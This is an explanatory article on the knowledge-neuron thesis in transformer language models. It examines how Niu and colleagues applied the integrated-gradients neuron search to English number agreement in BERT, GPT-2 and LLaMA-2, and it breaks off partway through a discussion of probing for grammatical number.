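# The knowledge-neuron thesis tested on grammar

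## What is the knowledge-neuron thesis, and why test it on grammar?

The knowledge-neuron thesis is a claim about how language models recall facts. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must store that association somewhere in its weights, the numbers set during training. According to the thesis, the model stores it in the feed-forward layers and, in the thesis's strongest form, in a few identifiable neurons for each fact. Much of the support comes from experiments in which researchers change those neurons, or the weights around them, and the model's answer changes.

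Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search and edits on English grammar. They found that agreement, the matching of forms in phrases such as "these books" and "the authors are", could be localised and shifted much as facts can. They concluded that the feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", regularities in the tokens a model produces in different contexts, and that these patterns are not knowledge. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the thesis claims and what its proponents measured.

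### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model that matter, give the standard account. Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___" can pick up something from the position of "Ireland". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward part) works on each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

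$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The formulas leave out a rescaling step. The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream, a view of the network that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every component only adds to this vector, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and we can ask how much any one component contributed to a prediction. Another matrix turns the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

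About two-thirds of the weights are in the MLPs, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) still gives that proportion for recent models. An MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first expands the residual-stream vector into a longer hidden vector, and the second brings it back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden vector, and its activation is the coordinate's value on a given input.

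### The MLP as a key-value memory

The same computation has a second description, and the thesis grew out of it. Write $k_i$ for the weights that lead into neuron $i$ and $v_i$ for the weights that lead out of it. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP is then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key $k_i$. The function $f$, which in the simplest case sets negative numbers to zero, turns this product into an activation. The layer then adds up the value vectors $v_i$, each weighted by its activation, so a neuron whose key doesn't match the input contributes little or nothing.

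Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what the keys and values of a trained model contain. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each of the model's 16 layers, 160 in all, and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for repeated patterns in the text and found at least one for every key. In the lower nine layers the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one key responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers the patterns were more often semantic, and one key responded to text about television shows.

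For the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the matrix that produces the model's output, which turns the vector into a ranking of the vocabulary. They checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the key's strongest trigger text. It almost never was in the lower ten layers. From the eleventh layer, the rate of agreement rose to 3.5%, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. One neuron in an upper layer had a value that favoured "part", and "part" was the next word for 92% of its fifty strongest triggers, as in "owing in large part".

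That example is a stock phrase, and the patterns in these observations need not be facts. Single neurons also didn't usually determine an output. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. This result makes it harder to argue that four neurons store a fact.

The key-value reading has nonetheless lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it, as the title reports, with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's activations into more readable features. Newer models use a gated MLP, in which two sets of incoming weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, replace the single key. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), which lists Llama-3 and Qwen3 among the gated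 models, shows that the sum survives the change:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Only the coefficient in front of each value vector is different.

### Facts in a handful of neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended this work from patterns to facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They write a fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and say a model knows the fact if it correctly fills the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They studied BERT-base, an early Google transformer trained to fill in blanks. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

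For each fact, Dai and colleagues scored every neuron by its estimated contribution to the probability of the right answer, and kept the high scorers that recurred across different phrasings of the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the recurrence threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the number reflects their search setup at least as much as how BERT works. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues picked the most active neurons instead, those figures were 2.85 and 1.92, so attribution finds neurons more specific to each fact than activation does.

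They then set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling those neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. The same operations on the most active neurons changed it by −1.47% and −1.27%. These changes are relative, so an average suppression would lower a right answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and that answer could easily remain the model's first choice.

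Dai and colleagues also collected passages from the web that mention both the head and the tail of a fact, hid the tail, and measured the activation of the fact's neurons. It averaged 0.485, against 0.019 for passages that mention only the head and −0.018 for random text. The neurons for the Dublin fact responded strongly to sentences calling Dublin the capital of Ireland and only weakly to one calling it Ireland's most iconic destination, although all of these sentences name both Dublin and Ireland. So the neurons responded to more than the two names, but the experiment does not show whether they tracked something close to the relation or the wording that usually goes with it.

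Finally, Dai and colleagues tried to replace ten facts from each relation. For each fact, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of the fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. With randomly chosen neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, but about two thirds of the edits failed. Erasing facts worked better. Zeroing the value vectors of twenty neurons common to birthplace facts roughly doubled BERT's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) on birthplace prompts and raised it by only 1.1% on other relations.

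Earlier work attributed factual knowledge to single neurons, most of them near the top of BERT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) attributed it instead to the weights of middle MLP layers in GPT models. The paper argues that these layers recall a subject's properties at the last token of its name. Its editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix in one of these layers to replace one fact.

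Researchers still build on these ideas. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats factual recall through MLP layers as empirically validated, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' attribution search to find and strengthen neurons for knowledge about social bias. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) goes further than the original claim in one respect, reporting single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one entity. Suppressing such a neuron impairs recall of facts about its entity, though the signals were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested. But *Darkness Visible* (2026) reran Dai and colleagues' search and concluded that the neurons it finds route information and store no facts.

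### From editing to storage

What connects the measurements to the word "knowledge" is an inference, and it helps to set it out in steps.

1. An edit confined to one place in the network (a few neurons, or one weight matrix) changes whether the model produces a given fact, and leaves most other outputs alone.
2. If an edit confined to one place changes a fact in this selective way, then that place stores the fact.
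3. Therefore that place stores the fact.

Experiments can test premise 1, and the numbers above are relevant to it. No experiment of this type directly tests premise 2, the step from cause to storage. Meng and colleagues come closest to stating premise 2 in print. They write that being able to insert a new fact that carries over to rephrasings and leaves other subjects unchanged would "demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms".

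Neither group relies only on this argument. Meng and colleagues traced which internal states carry a fact before they edited anything. Dai and colleagues present storage as a hypothesis, speak mostly of neurons that "express" a fact, and call their edits preliminary. But Niu and colleagues are right that the success of the edits made the thesis plausible to others, and they challenge the inference from editing.

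They do so by applying the argument to grammar. If the same search and edits work about as well on a rule of grammar, then Premise 2, with "rule" in place of "fact", implies that a few neurons store a rule of English. One may accept that conclusion or take it as a sign that the premise supports conclusions it shouldn't.

### Why grammar makes a good test

In the original work, Dai and colleagues expected their search to return some "false-positive" neurons that carry syntactic or lexical information. To filter these out, they kept only the neurons shared across phrasings. Niu and colleagues instead searched for neurons that carry grammatical information.

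Grammar is a practical test because it supplies a definite wrong answer. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, only one of which is grammatical. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, built from templates written by linguists and covering twelve areas of English grammar. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. As a check on the labels, twenty crowd workers judged a sample of pairs from every set, and their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

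For facts, the corresponding resource is ParaRel. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 phrasings for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. Dai and colleagues took their 27,738 facts from it. An item from each collection looks like this:

| | BLiMP (grammar) | ParaRel (fact) |
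|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Carl cures ___ horses. | Homeland originally aired on ___. |
| Right answer | those | Showtime |
| Wrong answer | that | NBC, ABC or any other network |
| A variant of the item | the same determiners with another noun | Homeland premiered on ___. |
| What settles the answer | number agreement in English | which network broadcast the series |

The two prompts are similar enough that the same method can be applied to both. In the notation of Niu and colleagues, the fact "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" has a source (Canada), a target (Ottawa) and a relation (capital). The grammar item has a source ("horses"), a target ("those") and, in place of the relation, a phenomenon (agreement between determiner and noun). Niu and colleagues treat agreement between subject and verb, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers back to, in the same way.

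Factual and grammatical edits differ in how the wrong answer is chosen. An experimenter who edits a model's answer for Canada's capital has to pick a false one, and the candidates are, as Niu and colleagues put it, "seemingly endless". There is no reason to pick Rome over Vienna, and an edit that works for one may fail for the other. For "those", the minimal pair supplies the alternative, a word that differs in number and little else. "The" and "two" would also be correct before "horses", but the test compares only the two words in the pair. BLiMP's templates do produce some odd sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddity doesn't affect the comparison.

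A model's answers about facts can also be inconsistent before anyone edits the model. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-base gave the same answer to two phrasings of a question only 58.5% of the time, even after they had restricted its choices to a list of suitable candidates. They did this because an unrestricted model may fill the blank with a word like "tv". If the answer already depends on the phrasing, it is unclear what researchers are looking for when they search for the neurons behind "the fact".

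Agreement is also a rule, not a fact about the world. "Carl cures those horses" is grammatical whether or not Carl has ever treated a horse. Because the rule is general, we can predict how far an edit should reach. Damage to the place that stores number agreement should affect "those horses", "these books" and "two dogs" alike, but leave "the" unchanged, since it goes with both singular and plural nouns. A single fact about Homeland allows far fewer such predictions.

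Agreement is a rule of English, but a model might get it right from counts of neighbouring words instead of following the rule. Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which uses only the frequencies of sequences of up to five words, on BLiMP. On the set that contains "Carl cures those horses" it scored 86%, not far behind the 93% of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. In a similar set that puts an adjective before the noun, as in "Some actors buy these gray books", the 5-gram model dropped to 53%, close to guessing, while GPT-2 scored 96%. So GPT-2 had learned something better than counts of adjacent words. But those counts are enough to solve most of the simplest determiner items, so a neuron that matters for those items could encode either the agreement rule or the frequencies of word sequences.

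### Formal and functional competence

The two columns of the table match a distinction that Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) draw in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* between formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, and functional competence, the ability to use language in real-world situations. They cite BLiMP as a test of formal competence, which includes choosing "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" despite the singular noun next to the verb. Functional competence includes knowledge of facts, reasoning and the understanding of other people.

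They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Brain imaging shows a network of regions that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, may still play chess and solve sums. The two competences are therefore separable in humans, and Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model with humanlike command of language might need specialised mechanisms for the formal part.

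Niu and colleagues also use the grammar test to ask whether the model has the division found in the brain. They reason that if one editing method works equally well on facts and agreement, a single mechanism probably handles both, and the model has no such division. This goes further than doubting premise 2, and the edits support it less well. A method that edits MLP neurons will select MLP neurons whatever the task, and it can work on two tasks that share no neurons. Settling the question requires directly comparing the components each task uses, which *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) set out to do.

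## How does the search for knowledge neurons work on a grammatical rule?

The search first scores the neurons and then filters them, whether the prompt tests grammar, such as "Carl cures ___ horses", or a fact about a capital city. Niu and colleagues took both steps from Dai and colleagues with little change, so the procedure's weaknesses affect the results for both grammar and facts.

### Scoring one neuron

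Let $\bar w$ be a neuron's activation when the model reads the prompt normally, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when we force that activation to the value $w$. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\gamma \bar w)\, d\gamma$$

The gradient $P'$ is how fast the probability changes with the activation. As $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient along the way, so the score is the activation times this average. Zero is a natural starting point because a neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the MLP's output.

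Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) devised this method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to find which parts of an input (such as the pixels of an image) account for a network's output. They averaged the gradient because its value at the actual input can mislead. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient on the flat part is zero even though the input affected the output.

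A made-up neuron shows the same problem. Suppose its activation is 2 and the probability of "those" is $P(w) = 0.2 + 0.4w - 0.1w^2$. At four evenly spaced activations we get:

| Activation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "those" | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| Gradient | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The gradient at the actual activation is zero, so on that measure alone the neuron would seem irrelevant. The average of the four gradients is 0.15, and multiplying it by the activation gives a score of 0.30. In practice the integral is always replaced by a sum like this one, with $m$ steps:

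$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)$$

Dai and colleagues use 20 steps, which gives 0.38 here, while the exact value is 0.40. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

The exact score is also $P(2) - P(0)$, or 0.60 minus 0.20, because integrating a rate of change gives the total change. So if only one neuron's activation changes, its score equals the probability the model loses when we set that neuron to zero. We could measure this directly by running the model with the neuron set to zero, but that would take a separate run for each of BERT's 36,864 neurons, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

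But that advantage requires scaling many neurons together. Dai and colleagues report that the search takes 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling each neuron separately would require 6.6 million gradient calculations in that time, which implies that they scaled neurons in groups. The scores in a group add up to the group's joint effect, but a neuron's score may no longer match the effect of suppressing that neuron alone.

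Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, checked the estimates from integrated gradients against interventions. They changed the activations of individual neurons, measured how steeply the right answer's probability rose or fell, and compared these slopes with the estimates. The correlation was 0.74 in BERT-base and 0.54 in Llama-2 7B. These figures suggest that the ranking of neurons is only approximate, although a slope is not quite the same quantity as the effect of suppression. The method is also slow on larger models, taking about 19 seconds in Llama-2 7B, compared with 0.15 seconds for the plain gradient.

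The search takes a lot of computation, as *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) also notes, but researchers have since used the same steps of scoring, selecting and intervening to look for neurons tied to particular languages and cultures. The score measures how much a neuron influences the output, which *Darkness Visible* argues should not be confused with storing knowledge.

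### How the search arrives at two to five neurons

For each prompt, the search keeps every neuron whose score is at least 20% of the highest score. It then keeps only the neurons that passed this test on at least 70% of the prompts for one item. If more than five neurons remain, the search raises the 70% threshold in steps of 5 percentage points; if fewer than two remain, it lowers the threshold. It stops when two to five neurons remain. Niu and colleagues describe this adjustment for each pair of words, whereas Dai and colleagues made it for each relation.

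For example, with ten prompts, one neuron might pass on all ten, two others on six, and the rest on four or fewer. If neurons must pass on at least 70% or 65% of the prompts, only one qualifies. At 60%, three qualify and the search stops.

The search method is thus partly responsible for the small final count, for grammar as for facts. If a rule depended on 500 neurons, the search would still tend to end with two to five. The first threshold is relative, so the best neuron on a prompt always passes it, even if every score is tiny. The search also discards neurons that lower the right answer's probability, which are common. In BERT-base, Zhao and colleagues found that raising a neuron's activation lowered the probability of the right answer about as often as it raised it (49.8% against 50.2%). When they added up the sizes of the neurons' effects, the total kept rising until they had included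 every neuron. A few neurons may still matter much more than the others, but researchers would have to intervene on them to show this.

The thresholds are a matter of choice. An open-source reimplementation of the search, *knowledge neurons*, uses 30% and 50% in its worked example. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* varied the first threshold from 10% to 50% and favoured a low one, and it also found that a strict sharing requirement discards useful neurons. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) ranks neurons with the same 20-step sum but decides how many to keep by intervening on the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 5%. Even the smallest of these sets would contain 37 neurons in a model the size of BERT-base.

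The search can also do without a fixed number. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a mask that ranks a model's components by importance. They then let only the top-ranked components run normally, replace the activations of the others with those from a contrasting prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. They repeat this for sets ranging from 0.1% of the components to all of them, which gives a curve of remaining behaviour against the number of components kept. The method beat integrated gradients on a standard benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour. They also added four subject-verb agreement tasks to the benchmark, with integrated gradients again among the baselines, so the older method is still used on grammar.

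### Three measures of localisation

Since the final count is nearly fixed in advance, Niu and colleagues used two other measures to compare facts with grammar. The first is the number of neurons that remain at the initial threshold of 70%. The second is the threshold at which the search stops. In the ten-prompt example, one neuron remains at 70%, and the search stops at 60%.

Neither the initial count nor the final threshold is easy to interpret. A low initial count could mean that one neuron dominates on every prompt, or that no neuron matters consistently. Averaged over the facts in a relation, the counts for BERT range from 0.17 to 28.99. An average of 0.17 means that no neuron passed for most of those facts, which is not strong localisation. The final threshold mostly repeats the information in the initial count, since the search raises the threshold when the count is high and lowers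 it when the count is low. The average final threshold is 0.515 for the relation with the lowest average count and 0.883 for the one with the highest.

The published figures for single relations also probably contain an error. In the list for BERT, the relation codes and the counts are both sorted as text, so 10.462 comes before 2.008. The counts for GPT-2 are sorted the same way. This is very unlikely to happen by chance across 34 relations, so the labels and results were probably sorted separately. Such an error wouldn't affect the overall range, but it would make claims about any one relation unreliable.

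The third measure uses no thresholds. It treats the scores of all neurons on one prompt as a vector, the prompt's attribution pattern, and asks how similar the patterns are across $n$ prompts. Niu and colleagues divide each pattern by its length and make the results the columns of a matrix $Y$. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, then finds the single direction that best fits all the columns. The square of the first singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, measures how good the fit is. It equals $n$ if all the patterns are parallel and 1 if they are all at right angles, so Niu and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

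$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

A simple case shows what the number means. The cosine of the angle between two patterns is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose every pair of patterns has the same cosine $c$, and $c$ is not negative. The matrix $Y^\top Y$, which lists the cosines, then has 1 on its diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. Each row sums to $1 + (n-1)c$, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue and therefore equal to $\sigma_1^2$. Substituting it gives

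$$R^2 = \frac{1 + (n-1)c - 1}{n-1} = c$$

With five patterns and a common cosine of 0.6, for example, $\sigma_1^2$ is 3.4 and $R^2$ is 2.4/4, or 0.6.

$R^2$ is a cleaner measure than the other two, but it measures consistency, not localisation. It would be 1 if one neuron received all the attribution on every prompt, but also if all 36,864 neurons received equal shares on every prompt. Intermediate values need care as well. If half the prompts in a set were singular and half plural, with identical patterns within each half and no overlap between the halves, $R^2$ would be just under 0.5, even though each half is perfectly consistent.

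### From phrasings of a fact to sentences with a determiner

For a fact, the related prompts phrase it in different ways, with about nine phrasings on average. For agreement, Niu and colleagues kept a determiner and a noun fixed and varied the rest of the sentence. In their main experiment, they used the BLiMP set that contains "Carl cures those horses". Each sentence in this set has "this", "that", "these" or "those" directly before a noun. The set's 1,000 sentence pairs contain 283 distinct determiner-noun pairs. They put each determiner-noun pair into all 1,000 sentences in place of the original determiner and noun, and ran the search on the results.

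That makes 283,000 prompts, more than the 253,448 that Dai and colleagues used for all their facts. Many of these prompts must be odd, as some of BLiMP's own sentences are, because a noun that suits one verb may not suit another.

All 1,000 prompts for "those horses" contain the same two words, so a neuron that passes the 70% threshold could be responding to plural number, to the word "those" or to this particular phrase. Only comparing different word pairs can separate these possibilities. A neuron for plural number should appear for "those" and "these" with many different nouns, but not for "this" and "that". Niu and colleagues looked for neurons with this pattern, then tested manually whether suppressing them changed the model's behaviour. This left one neuron for the singular and one for the plural.

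The comparison also makes up for a gap in the scoring. The attribution score uses only the probability of the right determiner, so a neuron that favours all determiners would score well on "those" even though it doesn't help the model choose between "those" and "that". Arora and colleagues avoid this by scoring the difference between the model's outputs for the right and wrong answers, so that a boost to both cancels out. In Niu and colleagues' search, a general determiner neuron would show up for both singular and plural pairs, and they could exclude it for that reason.

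They ran the search on BERT-base, the smallest version of GPT-2, and LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023. BERT processes the whole sentence before it fills a blank, so the target (here the determiner) can be anywhere in the sentence. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 process text from left to right and predict each token from the preceding ones alone. After "Carl cures", the input doesn't yet include "horses", so "that" is as grammatical a continuation as "those". Agreement with a later noun therefore can't explain why such a model assigns a higher probability to one of the two.

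Niu and colleagues therefore dropped the sets in which the target comes before the word it must agree with. This left sixteen sets for BERT and ten for the other two models. Only BERT could be tested on the set used in the main experiment. The developers of *knowledge neurons* point out that facts raise the same difficulty, because some ParaRel phrasings put the answer first.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 can still do the reverse task, predicting the noun from the determiner, as in "Craig explored that grocery ___", where the options are "store" and "stores". This is a harder test of the search because "this", "that", "these" and "those" differ in little besides number and distance, whereas a noun has a meaning of its own. A neuron can score highly on "store" because it promotes words for shops, singular or plural.

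## Is grammatical number found in as few neurons as a fact?

In BERT, grammatical number is found in as few neurons as a fact when the missing word is a determiner such as "those". Niu and colleagues found one neuron that goes with singular determiners (2096 in layer 10) and one that goes with plural determiners (1094 in layer 9), while Dai and colleagues had found about four neurons per fact. The match between grammar and facts is much weaker for two other models and for sentences in which the noun is missing, which Niu and colleagues' appendix covers.

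### Two neurons for four words

The search returned 37 different neurons across the 283 determiner-noun pairs in the main experiment, but it returned most of these neurons for only a few pairs. The table shows the six most frequent neurons and the share of each determiner's pairs for which the search returned each one. The figures come from the appendix, with the main text's figure in brackets where it differs.

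| Neuron | "this" | "that" | "these" | "those" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, 1094 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 10, 2096 | 88% (93%) | 81% (75%) | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 11, 1835 | 92% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| Layer 11, 2686 | 0% | 85% (81%) | 0% | 4% (0%) |
| Layer 11, 1723 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Layer 9, 2339 | 27% (33%) | 3% (0%) | 36% (32%) | 0% |

The search finds neuron 1094 for every plural pair and no singular pair. It finds neuron 2096 only for singular pairs, but not for all of them. The paper gives two sets of figures and doesn't explain why they differ. Two runs of the search could produce such differences, and in both sets neuron 2096 turns up for most singular pairs.

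On these figures, a better candidate for the singular would be neuron 1835 in layer 11, which the appendix lists for more singular pairs than neuron 2096. Niu and colleagues excluded it by hand because it scored very strongly on the few "these" pairs where it appeared, and because suppressing it, alone or together with 2096, didn't separate singular words from plural ones. If the 283 pairs divide about evenly among the four determiners, the 3% of "these" pairs where it appeared is only two pairs, so the decision must have rested mainly on the suppression test. That is a sensible way to choose a neuron, but it means that the two number neurons were found by a search and then selected using the suppression effect that the paper reports as a finding.

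The other three neurons in the table don't follow number. Neuron 2686 is associated with "that" and 1723 with "those". Neuron 2339 is associated with "this" and "these", the two determiners for things nearby, but only for about a third of their pairs. The search therefore picks up other properties of the four words along with number, as expected from a score based on the probability of one word.

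Adding up the columns of the full appendix table gives an average of 2.1 to 2.7 neurons per pair. The search's target of two to five largely fixes that number, so the overlap between pairs is again more informative, and we can estimate it from the same table. If the search returns neuron $i$ for a share $p_i$ of one determiner's pairs and a share $q_i$ of another's, then two pairs drawn at random, one from each, have on average

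$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

neurons in common. This comes to 1.0 for "these" and "those" and to 1.55 for "this" and "that". For determiners that differ in number it lies between 0.02 and 0.13. So word pairs with the same number share neurons about as much as facts with the same relation do (1.23 on average), and word pairs with different numbers share almost none. Because the estimate compares different determiners, neurons that merely promote one word, such as 1723, hardly affect it. This is good evidence for the parallel between grammar and facts, at least in BERT.

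Niu and colleagues also find the two neurons outside the main experiment, reporting them for all four BLiMP sets with a missing determiner, including the one with irregular plurals ("those oases") and the one with an adjective before the noun ("these gray books"). Counts of short word sequences barely help on the adjective set, so BERT must be using something better there, and the two neurons are part of how it produces the answer. But they may be only the last step, turning a number signal from elsewhere in the network into "these" or "those".

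What the two neurons do is less settled than where they are. The paper says that determiner-noun agreement is a fair description of what the plural neuron does, but a conference poster by Niu and colleagues says that the two are not neurons for grammatical number, because suppressing them also affects words that merely tend to occur with singular or plural nouns. Neurons that look specific to number are also found outside BERT. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a study of subject-verb agreement, describes a neuron in a late MLP layer that activates only when the subject is plural.

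### The three measures in three models

The paper's numerical comparison with facts covers only determiner-noun agreement. It compares eight BLiMP sets for BERT, and four for each of the other models, with 34 ParaRel relations. The table gives only ranges and medians because of the probable sorting error in the results for single relations.

| Model | Measure | Agreement, range | Facts, range | Facts, median |
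|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Neurons at the 70% threshold | 1.86–9.79 | 0.17–28.99 | 4.48 |
| BERT | Final threshold | 0.62–0.78 | 0.52–0.96 | 0.71 |
| BERT | $R^2$ | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | Neurons at the 70% threshold | 0.06–1.32 | 1.54–42.13 | 9.84 |
| GPT-2 | Final threshold | 0.45–0.62 | 0.65–0.95 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 | $R^2$ | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-2 | Neurons at the 70% threshold | 3.38–4.93 | 0.04–18.10 | 1.70 |
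| LLaMA-2 | Final threshold | 0.44–0.48 | 0.36–0.80 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-2 | $R^2$ | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 | 0.44 |

For BERT, Niu and colleagues report that agreement falls within the same range as facts. That is correct, but the range for facts is so wide that almost any result would fall within it. Stronger evidence is that all eight agreement sets have a higher $R^2$ than the median relation, so the attribution patterns for agreement are at least as consistent as those for a typical fact.

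In GPT-2, agreement scores lower than all 34 relations on all three measures. The highest $R^2$ for agreement is 0.24, while the lowest for any relation is 0.269. In the simplest set, which contains "Craig explored that grocery store", an average of 0.06 neurons per word pair pass the 70% threshold, so at most 6% of the pairs have any neuron that passes.

Two differences between the tests don't seem enough to explain this result. The first is that GPT-2 had to predict the noun, not the determiner, but BERT's $R^2$ is just as high when the noun is missing (0.56 to 0.67) as when the determiner is. The second is that the test is harder for agreement than for facts. The nine or so phrasings of a fact all express the same thing, whereas the 1,000 sentences for a word pair have only those two words in common, so their patterns should be less alike. This may well lower the scores for agreement,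 but the same difference applies to BERT, whose scores for agreement were about as high as for facts.

The results for LLaMA-2 are mixed. The two sets with irregular nouns have an $R^2$ of 0.46 and 0.48, slightly above the median relation. The other two have 0.24, lower than all but two or three relations. On average, more neurons pass at the 70% threshold than for a typical fact, yet the search ends at thresholds below 50%. Both can be true only if the number of neurons varies widely between word pairs, with too few for most pairs and a great many for some.

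Some of the LLaMA-2 figures may also be wrong. The simple set and the set with an adjective have identical neuron lists and identical values on all three measures, although their sentences differ. Most likely one set's results appear twice. The same may have happened in GPT-2, where the singular lists for the two adjective sets (regular and irregular nouns) contain the same 13 neurons, although the measures for those sets differ.

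So the parity between grammar and facts is a result about BERT. The paper's main text presents it with BERT's numbers, but the poster's heading, "Same localisation statistics for syntactic & factual tasks", omits that restriction. How well facts localise is also disputed. *Knowledge Localization*, a later reassessment of the thesis, argues that the assumption of a few neurons per fact is too rigid.

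### When the noun is missing

A determiner and its noun agree in number, so in "those horses" we can tell from either word that the other must be plural. If BERT had one neuron for the plural, we might expect that neuron to affect the model's prediction whichever word is missing.

Grammatical number doesn't seem to be found in as few neurons as a fact. For the four sets in which BERT has to fill in the noun, Niu and colleagues list between 21 and 34 neurons each for the singular and the plural. The simplest set has 34 for the singular and 27 for the plural. None of the eight lists contains neuron 2096 or 1094. Those two neurons are therefore specific to choosing a determiner, and "number neuron" is too broad a name for them.

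The long lists combine the results for many nouns, so they don't mean that each noun needs dozens of neurons. For a single word pair in the simplest set, an average of only 3.94 neurons pass at 70%. The determiner and noun results differ in how many items one neuron covers. Only four answers are possible when the determiner is missing, and one neuron covers every plural item. A missing noun has many possible answers, and a neuron can score well because it promotes one noun or a group of related ones.

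Still, seven neurons appear in all four plural lists: 698 and 2158 in layer 9, 845 and 1178 in layer 10, and 310, 532 and 2995 in layer 11. Three neurons in layer 11 appear in all four singular lists. Two of the sets use regular nouns such as "guys" and two use irregular ones such as "mice", so the seven plural neurons can't all be tied to particular nouns or to a final "-s". Neuron 2070 in layer 11 appears in three of the plural lists and is the only neuron listed for "themselves". BERT may therefore have plural neurons that are more general than 1094, but there are several of them, and the paper doesn't discuss them.

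Work with a different method also suggests that BERT has no single representation of number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, looked for the information about number that BERT actually uses to choose between "goes" and "go". They trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, to tell singular from plural in BERT's internal vectors. They then removed the direction that the classifier relied on. If $\theta$ is the classifier's list of weights, this means multiplying each vector by

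$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

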